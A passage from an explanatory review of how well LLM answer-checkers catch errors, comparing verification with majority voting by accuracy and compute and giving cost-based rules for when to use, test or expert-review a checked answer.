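To estimate how many errors the first checker had missed, the researchers took 300 claims that it had accepted. The second judge disputed 11 of them. An internist reviewed all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the 89. Five wrong claims in 100 would overstate the problem, because the disputed claims made up 11% of the review but under 4% of the 300. Weighting each group by its real share gives

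(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were small deviations. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another claim overstated the strength of a recommendation.

The 3.2% error rate among accepted claims is low mostly because the generator made few errors. Masimov and colleagues project that about 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were wrong. The checker had correctly flagged another 284 wrong claims. If both figures cover the same set of claims, as they seem to, the checker accepted 452 of 736 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of about 61%. The ends of the interval give rates of 25% and 77%. On the same assumption, about 95% of all claims were correct before checking, compared with 96.8% of accepted claims, so the verifier gain was less than two points.

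The paper also reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error after the system rewrote the flagged claims. That figure covers errors in claims the checker still rejected at the end and leaves out wrong claims it accepted. The projection implies about one accepted wrong claim for every four answers.

A single run flagged 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. Each run began with a newly written answer, so a run may have missed some errors because the generator didn't make them that time. The increase therefore may not come entirely from repeating the check.

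Checking the disputed claims is a better use of an expert's time, since 27% of them were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. There were only 11 disputed claims, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study also relied on one internist to approve the questions, confirm the errors and review the accepted claims.

### Checking or sampling more

The computation used for checking could instead generate more answers, from which the most common is chosen. In theory, a good checker needs far less computation to reach the same accuracy. Aksu considers a generator that is right 55% of the time and checkers that accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five independent checks has a more than 99.9% chance of being correct. Finding one takes a few dozen model calls, including those that generate new answers to replace rejected ones. A majority vote needs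 about 1,400 answers to reach the same level.

This calculation assumes that the votes are independent of each other and that the checks are too. Aksu also shows that a thousand votes with a correlation of 0.1 give a result no more stable than about ten independent votes. If the generator usually gets a particular question wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Adding checks that share errors also helps only up to a limit, so the calculation doesn't show which method is better for real models.

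Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured both on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Every method except the first had 100 answers to choose from.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Self-verification, in which the model checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
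| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Checking beat voting only when done well. Self-verification did worse than taking the first answer, and a plain average of the scores from ten highly ranked reward models did worse than voting.

The table compares the methods at the same number of answers, but Weaver uses more computation because it also runs more than 30 checkers on each answer. When the researchers compared the methods by total computation, voting stopped improving at about 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), while Weaver kept improving up to 512.

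Most of the compute Weaver uses is also avoidable. The researchers trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and beat voting by 23.2 points, while adding 0.57% to the compute needed to generate the answers. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%, so it may do worse on a new subject.

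These results come from an older generator. On about a fifth of the questions, a correct answer was among its 100 attempts but was not the most common one. With a better generator, agreement among samples can be a strong check by itself. In the main runs of Sedoc and colleagues, reporting an answer only when eight samples agreed did at least as well as questioning by a second model.

It makes sense to draw a few samples first. If their answers differ, a checker can choose between them, and more samples may produce a correct answer that was missing. If the answers all agree, more samples will probably repeat them, and the money is better spent on a check that uses other evidence.

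### What to do with a verdict

Whether a 92.3% chance is good enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose that a review by a person always finds the truth. Using an answer without review has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × the cost of an error, where *P* is the chance that the answer is correct. It is cheaper than reviewing when

*P* > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Aksu derives this threshold from Chow's rule. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the answer needs a 90% chance of being correct, and one acceptance in the first example is enough. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the answer needs a 99% chance, and no number of acceptances is enough because of the shared errors in that example.

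The table applies the rule to three outcomes. Agreement means every check accepted the answer or reached the same result. Disagreement means the checks split or the derivations gave different results. Rejection means every check judged the answer wrong.

| Outcome | An error costs about 2 reviews (50% needed) | An error costs about 10 reviews (90% needed) | An error costs 100 reviews or more (at least 99% needed) |
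|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Use the answer, unless the generator is usually wrong on such questions | Use it if blind reviews show that at least 90% of accepted answers are correct | Check it against a program, source or measurement, and have an expert review it unless blind reviews support the required level |
| Disagreement | Use it only if answers with split verdicts have mostly proved correct | Find the step or observation that separates the results and test it | Give an expert both derivations and the result of that test |
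| Rejection | Withhold it, or try a stronger generator | Test the objection before discarding or changing the answer | Have an expert examine the answer and the objection |

A blind review of 100 answers that finds no errors supports a level of only 97%. Reaching the level in the last column takes about 300 reviewed answers without an error, and until then an agreement is not enough reason to skip the expert.

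It is risky to let the generator automatically rewrite an answer after the checker rejects it. In the cardiology study, 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers came from the rewriting. Of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, 15 ended up as errors because the rewriter had instructions to fix claims that were already right.
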